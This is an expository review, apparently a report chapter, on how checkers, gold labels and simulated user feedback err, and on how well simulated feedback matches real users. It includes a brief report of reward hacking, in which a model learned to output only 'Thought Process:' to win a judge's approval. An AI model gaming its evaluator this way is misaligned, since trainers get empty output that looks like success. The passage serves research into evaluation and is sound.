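In mathematics, too, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one such checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on a standard set of problems and approved no wrong ones. A language-model judge on the same set rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and approved 33.6% of the wrong ones. Rule-based checkers can also approve wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes one that allows a small percentage error in numbers, so it accepts any answer that is off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or more.

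Judges may also ignore the label. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers in four datasets with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference supplied. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The accuracy of GPT-5, the newest judge tested, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Ignoring the label may help when the label is mistaken, but it does harm when the label records something the model couldn't know, such as a recent event or one customer's preference.

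### How often is the gold label wrong?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that engineers can often fix errors in the comparison, while errors in the label persist. A better measure may not help when the label is wrong. Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of the 200 questions they sampled because the gold answer was incorrect, so their correlations describe only how the measures perform when the labels are correct. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found pervasive label errors.

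The highest error rates come from SQL datasets. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used set of about 500 questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples that the team could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and SQL experts decided each case. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the gold query also counts kindergarten. When the team corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

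Other teams report much lower rates for BIRD, partly because they count different things as errors. Pei and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.9% of the gold queries are wrong in its development set, from which Mini-Dev is taken. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in that set, or 27%, but left a gold query alone if the improved version returned the same rows. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions as errors. This broader definition seems right for simulated feedback, because a user who meant the other reading of an ambiguous question would give different feedback.

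Some classification datasets seem to have more wrong labels than the bank's. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled three collections of social-media posts and found error rates of 23.3%, 31.7% and 48.7%. The highest rate was for hate speech, where annotators had often ignored who was speaking, for example when people used a slur about themselves.

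Wrong labels cause some correct outputs to fail and some wrong outputs to pass. *GBV-SQL* (2025) tested a system on the development set of Spider, an older SQL dataset, and then checked the set's gold queries. It found faulty gold queries for 183 of the questions the system had failed and 62 of those it had passed. Many of the 183 failures were probably false negatives. In the other 62 cases, the system passed because it returned the same result as a faulty query.

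### What each kind of error does to a learner

A false negative removes positive feedback, which is usually the most informative kind a learner gets. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting and notation. They then trained a model that made eight attempts at each problem and learned by comparing them, so it learned nothing from a problem when the checker rejected every attempt. At one point, the checker rejected every attempt on 50% of the problems, but only about 35% had no correct attempt.

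False negatives also favour systems that have learned a dataset's style. Pei and colleagues tested GPT-5, which had no special training on SQL datasets, and CodeS-15B, which did. Execution match approved 55.7% of GPT-5's queries and 50.8% of CodeS-15B's. ROSE, the measure closest to the experts, approved 88.9% and 49.0%. A simulated user based on execution match would have been about equally satisfied with both systems. Training a learner on that user's approval would push it towards the dataset's style as well as towards correct answers.

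A false positive rewards a mistake as if it were a correct answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compared false positives with false negatives by adding random errors of both kinds to the feedback on a programming model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean feedback. When the false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 70%, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

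False approvals can do much more harm when the model learns to produce an output that reliably triggers them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". A token F1 threshold has a milder flaw of the same kind. At 0.5, it gives a date with the right day and month the same approval whether or not the year is correct.

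## How are error, bias and silence added to the verdicts?

A program that compares outputs with gold labels always gives a verdict, and gives the same one whenever the output is the same. People rate in whole stars, disagree with one another, press the wrong button and usually give no feedback. To test whether a learning method can cope with such feedback, researchers alter the program's verdicts before the learner receives them. Some alterations are based on measurements of real people, and others are guesses.

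### Coarse, erratic and harsh raters

In an early attempt in 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber trained a model to translate TED talks from German or Chinese into English, using sentence-level BLEU scores in place of readers' ratings. They treated each score as an expert's considered opinion, then distorted it to imitate ordinary raters. With undistorted scores, one round of feedback raised the average score (out of 100) by 2.82 points for German, from 38.26, and by 1.08 points for Chinese, from 32.79. They wanted to know how much of this gain would remain when the scores were distorted.

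Coarse ratings did little harm. They applied the rounding formula given earlier with hand-picked numbers of rating levels, from two to eleven. With six or more levels, the system improved as much as it did with exact scores. The gain shrank as the number of levels fell, but the system still improved with only a thumbs up or thumbs down.

For the disagreement between raters they used real data. Several paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had each scored the same translations out of 100, for 7,200 sentences in all. Nguyen and colleagues took the average score *s* of each translation as the truth and measured how far individual workers strayed from it. Two straight lines roughly describe the standard deviation:

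σ(*s*) = 0.64*s* − 0.02 if *s* < 50, and 67 − 0.67*s* otherwise.

The simulated rating is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean *s* and a standard deviation that depends on *s*. Raters mostly agree about very good and very bad translations. At *s* = 95 the standard deviation is about 3 points, but at *s* = 50 it is more than 30, so one person can easily give a middling translation a 20 and another give it an 80.

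This distortion reduced the learner's gain the most. The gain did not fall when the variance was about a fifth of that found in the human ratings. At the full human variance, it fell by about 30%, which would leave roughly 2.0 points for German and 0.8 for Chinese.

To imitate harsh and generous raters, Nguyen and colleagues raised *s*, now on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power ρ. Harsh raters have a ρ above 1, and generous raters have a ρ below 1. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.008 at ρ = 4 and 0.74 at ρ = 0.25. Earlier research had found that untrained raters tend to be either harsh or generous, but Nguyen and colleagues chose the values of ρ themselves. Most of these values preserved at least 90% of the gain, though ρ = 4 removed 35% of it for Chinese.

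Skew probably did so little damage because better translations still get higher scores, and the learner compares each score with a predicted score. A mix of harsh and generous raters would be harder to learn from, because a translation's score would depend on who rated it.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that realistic noise does not significantly reduce what the system learns. That seems too optimistic, because the only distortion they fitted to human data removed almost a third of the gain. Their simulated errors also don't depend on the sentence, as they acknowledge, so the errors average out over many ratings. The system had already seen over 95% of the feedback sentences in its initial training, so the gains mostly show improvement on familiar material. On new talks, clean feedback added 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese, measured with a different version of BLEU.

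### Reversing verdicts at random

Researchers usually distort positive or negative verdicts by reversing each one with a fixed probability *f*, regardless of the output. Both Gao and colleagues and Monea and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier.

Suppose the system is right with probability *p*. It gets approval for a right answer if the program leaves the verdict alone, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *f*), and for a wrong answer if the program reverses the verdict, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The observed approval rate *q* is the sum:

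*q* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*p*.

A bank assistant that is right 70% of the time, with 20% of its verdicts reversed, therefore gets approval for 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62% of its answers. Anyone who knows *f* can work backwards:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*) = (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7.

The correction magnifies any error in the measured approval rate by a factor of 1.25 when *f* is 0.1, 1.67 when *f* is 0.2 and 2.5 when *f* is 0.3. When *f* is 0.5, approval is random and the accuracy cannot be recovered. A wrong guess at *f* also makes the accuracy estimate wrong. The same 62% approval rate would imply an accuracy of 65% if *f* were 0.1 and 80% if it were 0.3.

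When each verdict is reversed at random with probability *f*, simulated users approve a right answer with probability 1 − *f* and any wrong answer with probability *f*. The reversals slow learning, but as long as *f* is below one half, the right answer still has the highest approval rate, and a learner can identify it with enough feedback.

### Is it worth keeping the rejections?

In November 2026, Yuan applied this correction to simulated feedback and also examined the common practice of training a model only on the answers that users approved. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model already trained to sort other kinds of messages. For each Banking77 message, it chose among ten options: the right intent, eight wrong ones and "other", which was always wrong. This is easier than choosing among all 77 intents. The model's logged answers were right 74% of the time.

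Yuan then trained the model on 5,000 of these records in two ways. Approvals-only training treats each approved answer as a gold label. Training on both outcomes minimises (*r* − *pₐ*)², where *pₐ* is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose, and *r* is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Approvals therefore raise *pₐ* and rejections lower it.

With clean verdicts, training on approvals only raised accuracy on the bank messages from 85.1% to 90.5%, training on both outcomes raised it to 93.1%, and training on all the gold labels raised it to 94.6%. The gap between approvals only and both outcomes was much larger on a dataset of short messages labelled with one of six emotions. Accuracy there started at 54.0% and reached 61.5% with approvals only, 82.7% with both outcomes and 87.1% with all the labels. More than half of the model's logged answers on the emotion data were wrong,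 so approvals-only training discarded most of the log and kept only the messages the model already classified correctly. Each approvals-only figure comes from a single training run, but a 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models that Monea and colleagues tested did better without their wrong answers, but those answers were given in a prompt, whereas Yuan's training changes the model's parameters directly. Rejections also provide more information when there are fewer options. By the calculation used earlier, ruling out one of 77 equally likely options supplies 0.019 bits, one of ten supplies 0.15 and one of six supplies 0.26. On the bank messages, 27% of the rejections were for "other", so the model could also learn simply never to choose it. Learning from rejections would probably help less with all 77 intents on offer.

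Adding rejections to the training data also made the model less overconfident. Suppose the bank acts automatically whenever the model gives its answer a probability of at least 95%. A model trained only on approvals would handle 92% of the messages this way and get about 6% of those wrong. A model trained on approvals and rejections would handle 74% and get 1.4% of those wrong.

Yuan then reversed some of the verdicts on the bank messages. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

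| Verdicts reversed | Accuracy, approvals only | Accuracy, both outcomes | Calibration error, both outcomes | The same after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 92.9% | 2.6 | not needed |
| 10% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 86.6% | 90.7% | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 21.4 | 6.8 |

Accuracy fell slowly, but confidence fell much more. With 20% of verdicts reversed, the model trained on both outcomes was right 90.7% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of 74.3%. The formula for *q* gives almost the same figure, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.907 = 0.744. The model had learned how often users would approve its answers, which is lower than how often the answers were right. Applying the correction to 74.3% gives 90.5%, close to the true accuracy.

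The correction can't be perfect, because a model's probabilities must add up to 1 and the approval rates it has to match can add up to more. With ten options and 20% reversals, the rates are 0.8 for the right option and 0.2 for each of the nine wrong ones, which add up to 2.6. The correction is also unsuitable for approvals-only training, which leaves out the rejections a model needs to learn an approval rate. In that setting, it raised the calibration error at 20% reversals from 5.0 to 10.5 points.

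Training for too long was a bigger danger. With 30% of verdicts reversed, the model trained on both outcomes eventually memorised individual reversed verdicts, and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, well below where it had started. Yuan avoided this by setting aside a tenth of the log and keeping the version of the model that best predicted the feedback in that tenth. This requires no gold labels, so a company could do it too.

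A company could not easily copy the correction, though, because the calculation requires the rate *f*. Yuan knew *f* only because he had set it. As he warns, the rate is unknown for real users, whose errors are also less evenly spread than his random reversals.

### Errors that lean one way

A more flexible model gives each user separate error rates for right and wrong answers. Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, used γ for the probability that a user approves a right answer and δ for the probability that the user rejects a wrong one. The approval rate is then

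*q* = γ*p* + (1 − δ)(1 − *p*).

Random reversal is the special case in which γ and δ both equal 1 − *f*. An easily pleased user has γ near 1 and δ near 0, and a grumpy one has the opposite.

Correcting for the wrong kind of error can be very misleading. If customers approve 95% of right answers but reject only 40% of wrong ones, a system that is right half the time would get approval for 77.5% of its answers (0.475 + 0.3). A researcher who assumed that 20% of verdicts were reversed at random would wrongly estimate that the system was right 96% of the time.

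To find realistic error rates, Sharma and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to check a weak classifier's guesses. The workers' verdicts disagreed with the gold labels 27.1% of the time for guesses about whether a phrase from a film review was positive, and 33.9% of the time for guesses about which of 20 topics a piece of news belonged to. The second figure is higher than any rate that Yuan, Gao and colleagues or Monea and colleagues tried. All the workers had strong records on the site, and many were reliable on both right and wrong guesses, but some approved almost everything and others rejected almost everything.

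These figures may overstate how often users err. The topics include overlapping pairs such as "autos" and "motorcycles", so some disagreements could be reasonable. The workers also judged texts other people had written, not answers to their own questions.

Giving each user two error rates still treats all wrong answers alike, but the most harmful errors favour a particular kind of wrong answer. Suppose readers approve a fluent mistranslation 80% of the time and a clumsy but correct translation 60% of the time. A learner that follows their feedback will come to rank the mistranslation higher, and averaging over more feedback will only reinforce that ranking, because the mistranslation really does have the higher approval rate.

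The closest experimental evidence comes from work on wrong labels in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts each problem repeatedly and learns from a program's verdicts. If a label is wrong, the program makes the same mistake on every attempt. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that the effect depends on whether the model ever produces the wrong answer recorded in the label. Training reinforces that answer if the model produces it; otherwise, the program rejects every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem.

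*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests the more harmful case by replacing some of the gold answers with the model's own most frequent mistake. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most models performed nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, while Llama got worse from 50%. In mathematics, Llama learned the wrong answers as readily as the right ones, so its scores during training were almost the same however many labels were wrong, and the approval rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

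*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by contrast, reports measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong, and no safe level of noise. The disagreement may be partly about how small a loss must be to count as harmless. Even with every label wrong, accuracy on the three mathematics tests was only 8.6 to 11.4 points lower than with clean labels.

These results are mildly reassuring about scattered errors. They are weaker evidence about biased users, because a corrupted label affects only one problem, while a preference for fluent but wrong answers would skew the whole dataset in the same direction.

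### From a score to a like, a dislike or nothing

When a simulation only reverses verdicts, every simulated user still responds. MemoryBench, a benchmark by Ai and colleagues, instead gives each chatbot response a satisfaction score, then converts that score into a like, a dislike or no reaction.

For questions with a checkable answer, the score comes from the gold label. In DialSim, which has questions about the plots of television comedies, a right answer scores 9 and a wrong one 3. LoCoMo contains questions about long conversations, and its scores are based on token F1. An F1 of at least 0.9 scores 10, at least 0.8 scores 9, and 0.5 scores 6. These scores therefore have the weaknesses of F1 described earlier. For open-ended tasks such as writing, a language model reads the reference answer or marking criteria and gives a score from 1 to 10.

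Two curves turn a score *S* into the probability of a reaction:

P(like | *S*) = *c*_L · σ(1.5(*S* − 7.5)),

P(dislike | *S*) = *c*_D · σ(−1.5(*S* − 4.5)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. (It has nothing to do with the standard deviation above.) The number 1.5 sets how steep each curve is, while 7.5 and 4.5 are the midpoints, the scores at which each probability reaches half its maximum. The constants *c*_L and *c*_D are the maximums.

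Ai and colleagues chose the constants so that 6.5% of responses would get a reaction and 86% of those reactions would be likes. The overall probability is therefore 0.065 × 0.86 = 0.0559 for a like and 0.065 × 0.14 = 0.0091 for a dislike. Given how often each score occurred in their data, these probabilities require a *c*_L of about 0.086 and a *c*_D of about 0.152. A response that scores 8 has a 0.086 × σ(0.75) = 5.8% chance of a like. Even a response that scores 10 has only an 8.4% chance, and the worst possible response has a 15.1% chance of a dislike.

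Out of 10,000 responses, about 559 get a like, 91 get a dislike and 9,350 get no feedback. The next table breaks these numbers down by score, using the published probabilities and score frequencies.

| Satisfaction score | Responses | Likes | Dislikes | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 594 | 0 | 76 | 518 |
| 5 to 7 | 2,046 | 50 | 12 | 1,984 |
| 8 to 10 | 7,360 | 509 | 3 | 6,848 |
| All | 10,000 | 559 | 91 | 9,350 |

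The simulated users don't react to 87% of the bad responses, but they almost never like one. Sharma and colleagues' workers, by contrast, approved almost everything. A learner in this benchmark therefore gets little feedback but can trust nearly all of it. It can infer very little from silence, because bad responses make up 5.5% of the responses that got no reaction, close to their 5.9% share of all responses.

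### Which of these numbers come from real users?

Only the two overall rates come from user data, each from a different product. Ai and colleagues took the 6.5% from *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which counted reactions per turn from users of a public chatbot, and the 86 to 14 split from Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 report on ChatGPT use. The split matters a great deal for a learner that needs examples of failure. Likes and dislikes were almost equally common for the smaller BlenderBot model, and at that ratio the 650 reactions would be roughly 340 likes and 310 dislikes.

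Ai and colleagues set everything else themselves, including the midpoints, the steepness, the F1 cut-offs and the scores of 3 and 9. They also made simulated users four times as likely to copy a response as to like it when the task calls for a long text. Users never copy responses to tasks that call for a short answer. Ai and colleagues encourage other researchers to change the curves to simulate more or less critical users.

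Ai and colleagues calculated separate probabilities for DialSim so that its overall rates of likes and dislikes would match those of the other datasets. A right answer in DialSim has a 9.9% chance of a like and a wrong one has a 2.1% chance of a dislike, which implies that about 43% of the answers were wrong. In the datasets behind the table, only 6% of responses scored 4 or less. DialSim's simulated users therefore see about seven times as many bad answers but press "dislike" no more often, whereas real users would be expected to complain more about a system that fails more often.

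Ai and colleagues also checked whether chatbots could learn from the simulated likes. They gave several systems 394 liked conversations to draw on for legal tasks and 517 for academic ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best system scored 0.502 on legal tasks, compared with 0.464 for the same language model without feedback. On academic tasks, none of the systems that looked up past conversations beat the plain model's 0.715, and retraining the model on liked answers raised its score only to 0.719.

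Adding random amounts to the satisfaction scores made the likes less reliable, and at the highest setting it changed 61% of the scores. As this noise increased, two of the four systems tested on legal tasks became clearly worse, while one that searched past conversations by keyword lost only a little. Another test moved the midpoint of the "like" curve to make the simulated users pickier or more generous. The keyword system did better with picky users, whose likes went mostly to excellent responses. A system called A-Mem did best with moderately generous users, perhaps because it benefited from having more examples.

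A simpler way to add silence is to give feedback only on the most extreme conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes an experiment that gave a thumbs up to the top sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs down to the bottom sixteenth, because language models told to give feedback only occasionally were very bad at it. Under this rule, likes and dislikes are always equally common.

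### A fixed action for every verdict

At the other extreme, a simulation can assign each verdict its own user action, with no randomness. *Pistis-RAG* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2024) does this with multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. A program extracts the chosen option's letter from the model's reply. If the letter is correct, the simulated user copies the reply. If it is incorrect, the user asks the model to regenerate the reply. If the program finds no answer, the user presses "dislike".

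Bai and colleagues used this feedback to improve the worked examples that a language model sees before each question. The order of these examples affects how well the model answers, so they trained a ranking system on 10 million sets of five examples, each with its simulated reaction. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 52.6% on the English questions and from 77.9% to 83.4% on the Chinese ones.

No human expressed a preference in this experiment, although they present the result as better alignment with human preferences. "Copy" and "regenerate" are new names for "correct" and "incorrect", so the experiment shows that the ranking system can learn from full knowledge of which replies were right.

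The two action models produce very different data from the same answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 7,000 right. Under the fixed mapping, its log would contain 7,000 copies and 3,000 regeneration requests or dislikes. Under the rules of Ai and colleagues, it would contain no copies, because the answers are short, and about 650 likes and dislikes if they adjusted the constants to match their usual totals.

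## How is the match between simulated and real feedback measured?

To find out which of those two logs is closer to a real one, researchers need reactions from real users and a **fidelity measure**, a statistic that compares simulated feedback with real feedback. A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. Measures can compare reactions to a single output, the habits of whole populations, how reactions change when the system changes, or the conclusions a researcher would draw from the feedback.

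### Reactions to the same output

The simplest measure is **percentage agreement**, the share of outputs on which the simulated and the real user give the same verdict. It is misleading when most feedback is positive. Suppose a real user and a simulated user judge the same 100 answers and each approve 90 of them:

| | Real user approves | Real user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user approves | 82 | 8 |
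| Simulated user rejects | 8 | 2 |

The simulated user and the real user agreed on 84 of 100 answers, but the simulated user rejected only two of the ten answers that the real user rejected. A program that rejected ten answers at random would agree with the real user on 82, on average.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each source kept its approval rate but gave its verdicts at random. Here *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A simulated user that approved all 100 answers would raise the agreement to 90% and lower kappa to 0.

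The same raw agreement can also come with a much better match. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 check the quality of their recorded conversations and compared its verdicts with one author's on 51 of them. The two agreed on 43, which is again 84%. But the author had rejected 11 conversations and the model rejected nine of those, so kappa was about 0.6. Kappa doesn't measure the direction of the errors, so a lenient simulator and a harsh one can get the same score.

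**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to three or more raters. The formula is the same, but *p*ₒ becomes the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the outputs, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each verdict's overall share. Suppose three users judge four answers. All three like the first two, two of them like the third, and none like the fourth. The shares of agreeing pairs are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1, so *p*ₒ = 0.83. Eight of the 12 verdicts are likes, so *p*ₑ = (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56 and κ = 0.63. Fleiss' kappa is better for measuring agreement among people than for testing a simulator, because it treats all raters alike, and one simulated rater among several people could be wrong quite often without lowering the score much.

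When criticisms matter most, researchers can calculate an F1 score for predicting when a real user criticises. Precision is the share of the simulator's criticisms that match a criticism by the real user, and recall is the share of the real user's criticisms that the simulator reproduced. In the table above, both are 2/10, so F1 is 0.2. The 82 shared approvals don't count towards the score.

The F1 score depends on how common criticism is in the test data. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reports that real users criticised the chatbot in 14% of turns and praised it in 1%. Its test set contains extra conversations with criticism, which raises the share of critical turns to 37%. A simulator that complained at every turn would get an F1 of 0.25 at the natural rate and 0.54 on the test set, so scores from different test sets are not comparable. The score also treats praise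 and neutral replies as the same.

For star ratings, the usual measure is the **mean absolute error**, the average size of the gap between the simulated and the real rating:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*s*_sim − *s*_real|.

Mean absolute error (MAE) can favour the less useful simulator. Suppose 90 users give five stars and ten give one. A simulator that always gives five is wrong by four stars on ten answers, so its MAE is 0.4. A simulator that gives 4.5 stars to every answer rated five and 1.5 to every answer rated one has a larger MAE, 0.5, although it identifies every unhappy user. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings, would favour the second simulator, but it would also give a perfect score to a simulator whose ratings were all one star too high.

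### Habits of a whole population

In a conversation, real and simulated users soon stop reacting to the same outputs, because the system answers each of them differently. Researchers then compare how often each group does something. Zhou, Sun and colleagues use the **Dice ratio** of the two rates:

Dice = 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulated rate and *H* the human one. One of their simulators was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 30.6 / 64.3 = 0.48. Equal rates give 1.

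A simulator can match the overall feedback rate of real users but get the rates for particular groups wrong. Suppose real novices complain 30% of the time and real experts 10%, but the simulator swaps these rates. With equal numbers of novices and experts, real and simulated users both complain 20% of the time overall, and the Dice ratio is a perfect 1. Comparing real and simulated users within each group would reveal the error.

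The **calibration error** guards against one kind of cancelling. It compares how often an AI agent completes tasks with simulated and with real users, after sorting the tasks into *B* groups by difficulty:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) · |*p*_sim(*b*) − *p*_real(*b*)|,

where *n_b* of the *N* tasks are in group *b* and *p* is the agent's success rate there. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent completes 90% of them with simulated users and 80% with real ones. On the hard half it completes 40% and 50%. Both overall success rates are 65%, but the calibration error is 0.10.

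Errors can still cancel within a difficulty group. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) also compares outcomes task by task, averaging an F1 score for successes with one for failures. If an agent succeeds on six of ten tasks with people and six with simulated users, but only two of those tasks are the same, the success rates match exactly while the average F1 score is 0.17. Neither measure covers user satisfaction, since a customer can get a refund and still resent how long it took.

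**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares two whole distributions of behaviour, *P* for real users and *Q* for simulated ones. With *M* as the average of the two, it is

JS = ½ Σ *P*(*c*) ln(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) ln(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)),

summed over every kind of behaviour *c*. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. If real users accept an answer 60% of the time, rephrase 30% and complain 10%, while simulated users accept 80%, rephrase 20% and never complain, the divergence is only 0.047. A low value can therefore conceal the complete absence of a rare but important reaction.

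The result also depends on how behaviour is grouped. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how each user behaved, then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. Fifteen people were given sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and asked to pick the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for agreement between them, which suggests that the clusters group similar behaviour. When the researchers used the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

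Another approach is to train a **classifier to tell simulated users from real ones**. If the simulator were perfect, a classifier tested on equal numbers of each would be right 50% of the time. In *ConvApparel*, a study of people shopping for clothes with a chatbot, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that was right 99% of the time. A simple one that used only words and pairs of words reached 92%. High accuracy shows that simulated and real users differ, but the difference may only be in phrasing that doesn't affect the feedback. The first classifier also gave all the simulators scores close to zero, so it couldn't help in choosing between them.

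### Changes in reaction

All the measures so far test either agreement on individual cases or **level match**, which means that simulated users react in a given way as often as real users do. **Effect match** means that simulated reactions change as much as real ones when the system's behaviour changes. A company that wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot will annoy people needs to test effect match.

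Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measures effect match with a **stance gap**. He took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. If Δ is the rate of pushback after a challenge minus the rate after an endorsement, the stance gap is

*D* = Δ_sim − Δ_real.

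When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, so Δ_real is 12.3 percentage points. The main simulator pushed back after 27.1% of both, so Δ_sim is 0 and *D* is −12.3 points. A simulator with rates of 30.5% and 18.2% would have a Δ_sim of 12.3 points, so its *D* would be 0 even though both rates would be ten points too high.

*D* can change a lot with the definition of pushback. The simulator often responded to a challenge by restating its request ("I meant ..."), and when Huang counted such replies as pushback, *D* moved to about +3 points. The assistant also didn't challenge users at random, so conversations with challenges may have differed in other ways from those without.

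Meshi and colleagues avoided that second problem by randomly assigning shopping tasks to a helpful assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one. Reported frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the unhelpful one. They then built simulators from conversations with one assistant and tested them on conversations with the other. A simulator that only repeats what it learned from shoppers who had the helpful assistant will fail this test, even if it matches those shoppers well.

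Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, measure how much likelier a negative reaction becomes after the system makes an error. They convert the gap between simulated and real users into a score:

*S* = 100 · (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2).

Even a poor simulator can score very high on this scale. With Huang's figures, a simulator that did not respond to the change at all scores 94 out of 100.

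How closely simulated feedback matches the level of real feedback is a poor guide to how closely it matches the effect of a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment that tried to change their views and behaviour on climate change. Across countries, the correlation between the error in the simulated answers and the error in the estimated effects was only 0.10. When they chose the prompt that best matched individual answers, the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The study used survey answers rather than product feedback, and its models were small and are now well out of date, but nothing about chatbot users suggests that the two kinds of match would be more closely related for them.

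### Do both sources lead to the same conclusion?

Researchers often want to know only which of several systems is best. They can rank the systems once by simulated feedback and once by real feedback, then compare the rankings with **Kendall's τ**:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four systems make six pairs, so if the two rankings disagree on only one pair, τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ means little with very few systems, since a random ranking of three systems has a one-in-six chance of a perfect τ.

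A simulator can also rank systems in the right order while giving them very inaccurate scores. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) gives the example of two systems that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator scores them 0.05 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the systems correctly, but the first shows a difference of 0.75 where the real difference is 0.1.

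A simulator can distort a ranking of agents without behaving in an obviously odd way. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users. In one case, they told the users to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors and thanking it more warmly. None of four earlier sets of fidelity measures detected this fault, though agreement between the simulated and real rankings fell slightly, by 0.04. Across all ten faults, the sets detected between none and six each, and some of their combined scores rose when simulated users accepted broken work.

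Zhou, Hsu and colleagues caught all ten faults with their own measures, but they had also designed the faults, and they counted a fault as caught if any one measure fell. In one case, one fault hid another. The simulator normally talked for longer than real users do, so cutting its conversations short made the simulated population look more realistic.

### How closely do people match each other?

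A simulator's score needs to be compared with a human one, because two groups of people won't match perfectly either. The **human-human ceiling** is the score that one group of real users gets when compared with another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had three groups of people role-play customers on the same 165 tasks. On their index from 0 to 100, which averages four sets of Dice ratios with scores for calibration and ratings, people scored 92.7 against each other and the best simulator scored 76.0. The calibration error between groups of people was 0.081, so the error of 0.096 for one of their simulators is about as low as could be hoped for.

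Mehri and colleagues found a divergence of 0.028 between real users with similar coding goals and 0.020 between those with similar writing goals. In Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison, two people doing the same writing task ended up with documents that differed in quality by 0.85 to 1.48 points on a ten-point scale. An error of one point on that scale would be within the range of differences between two people.

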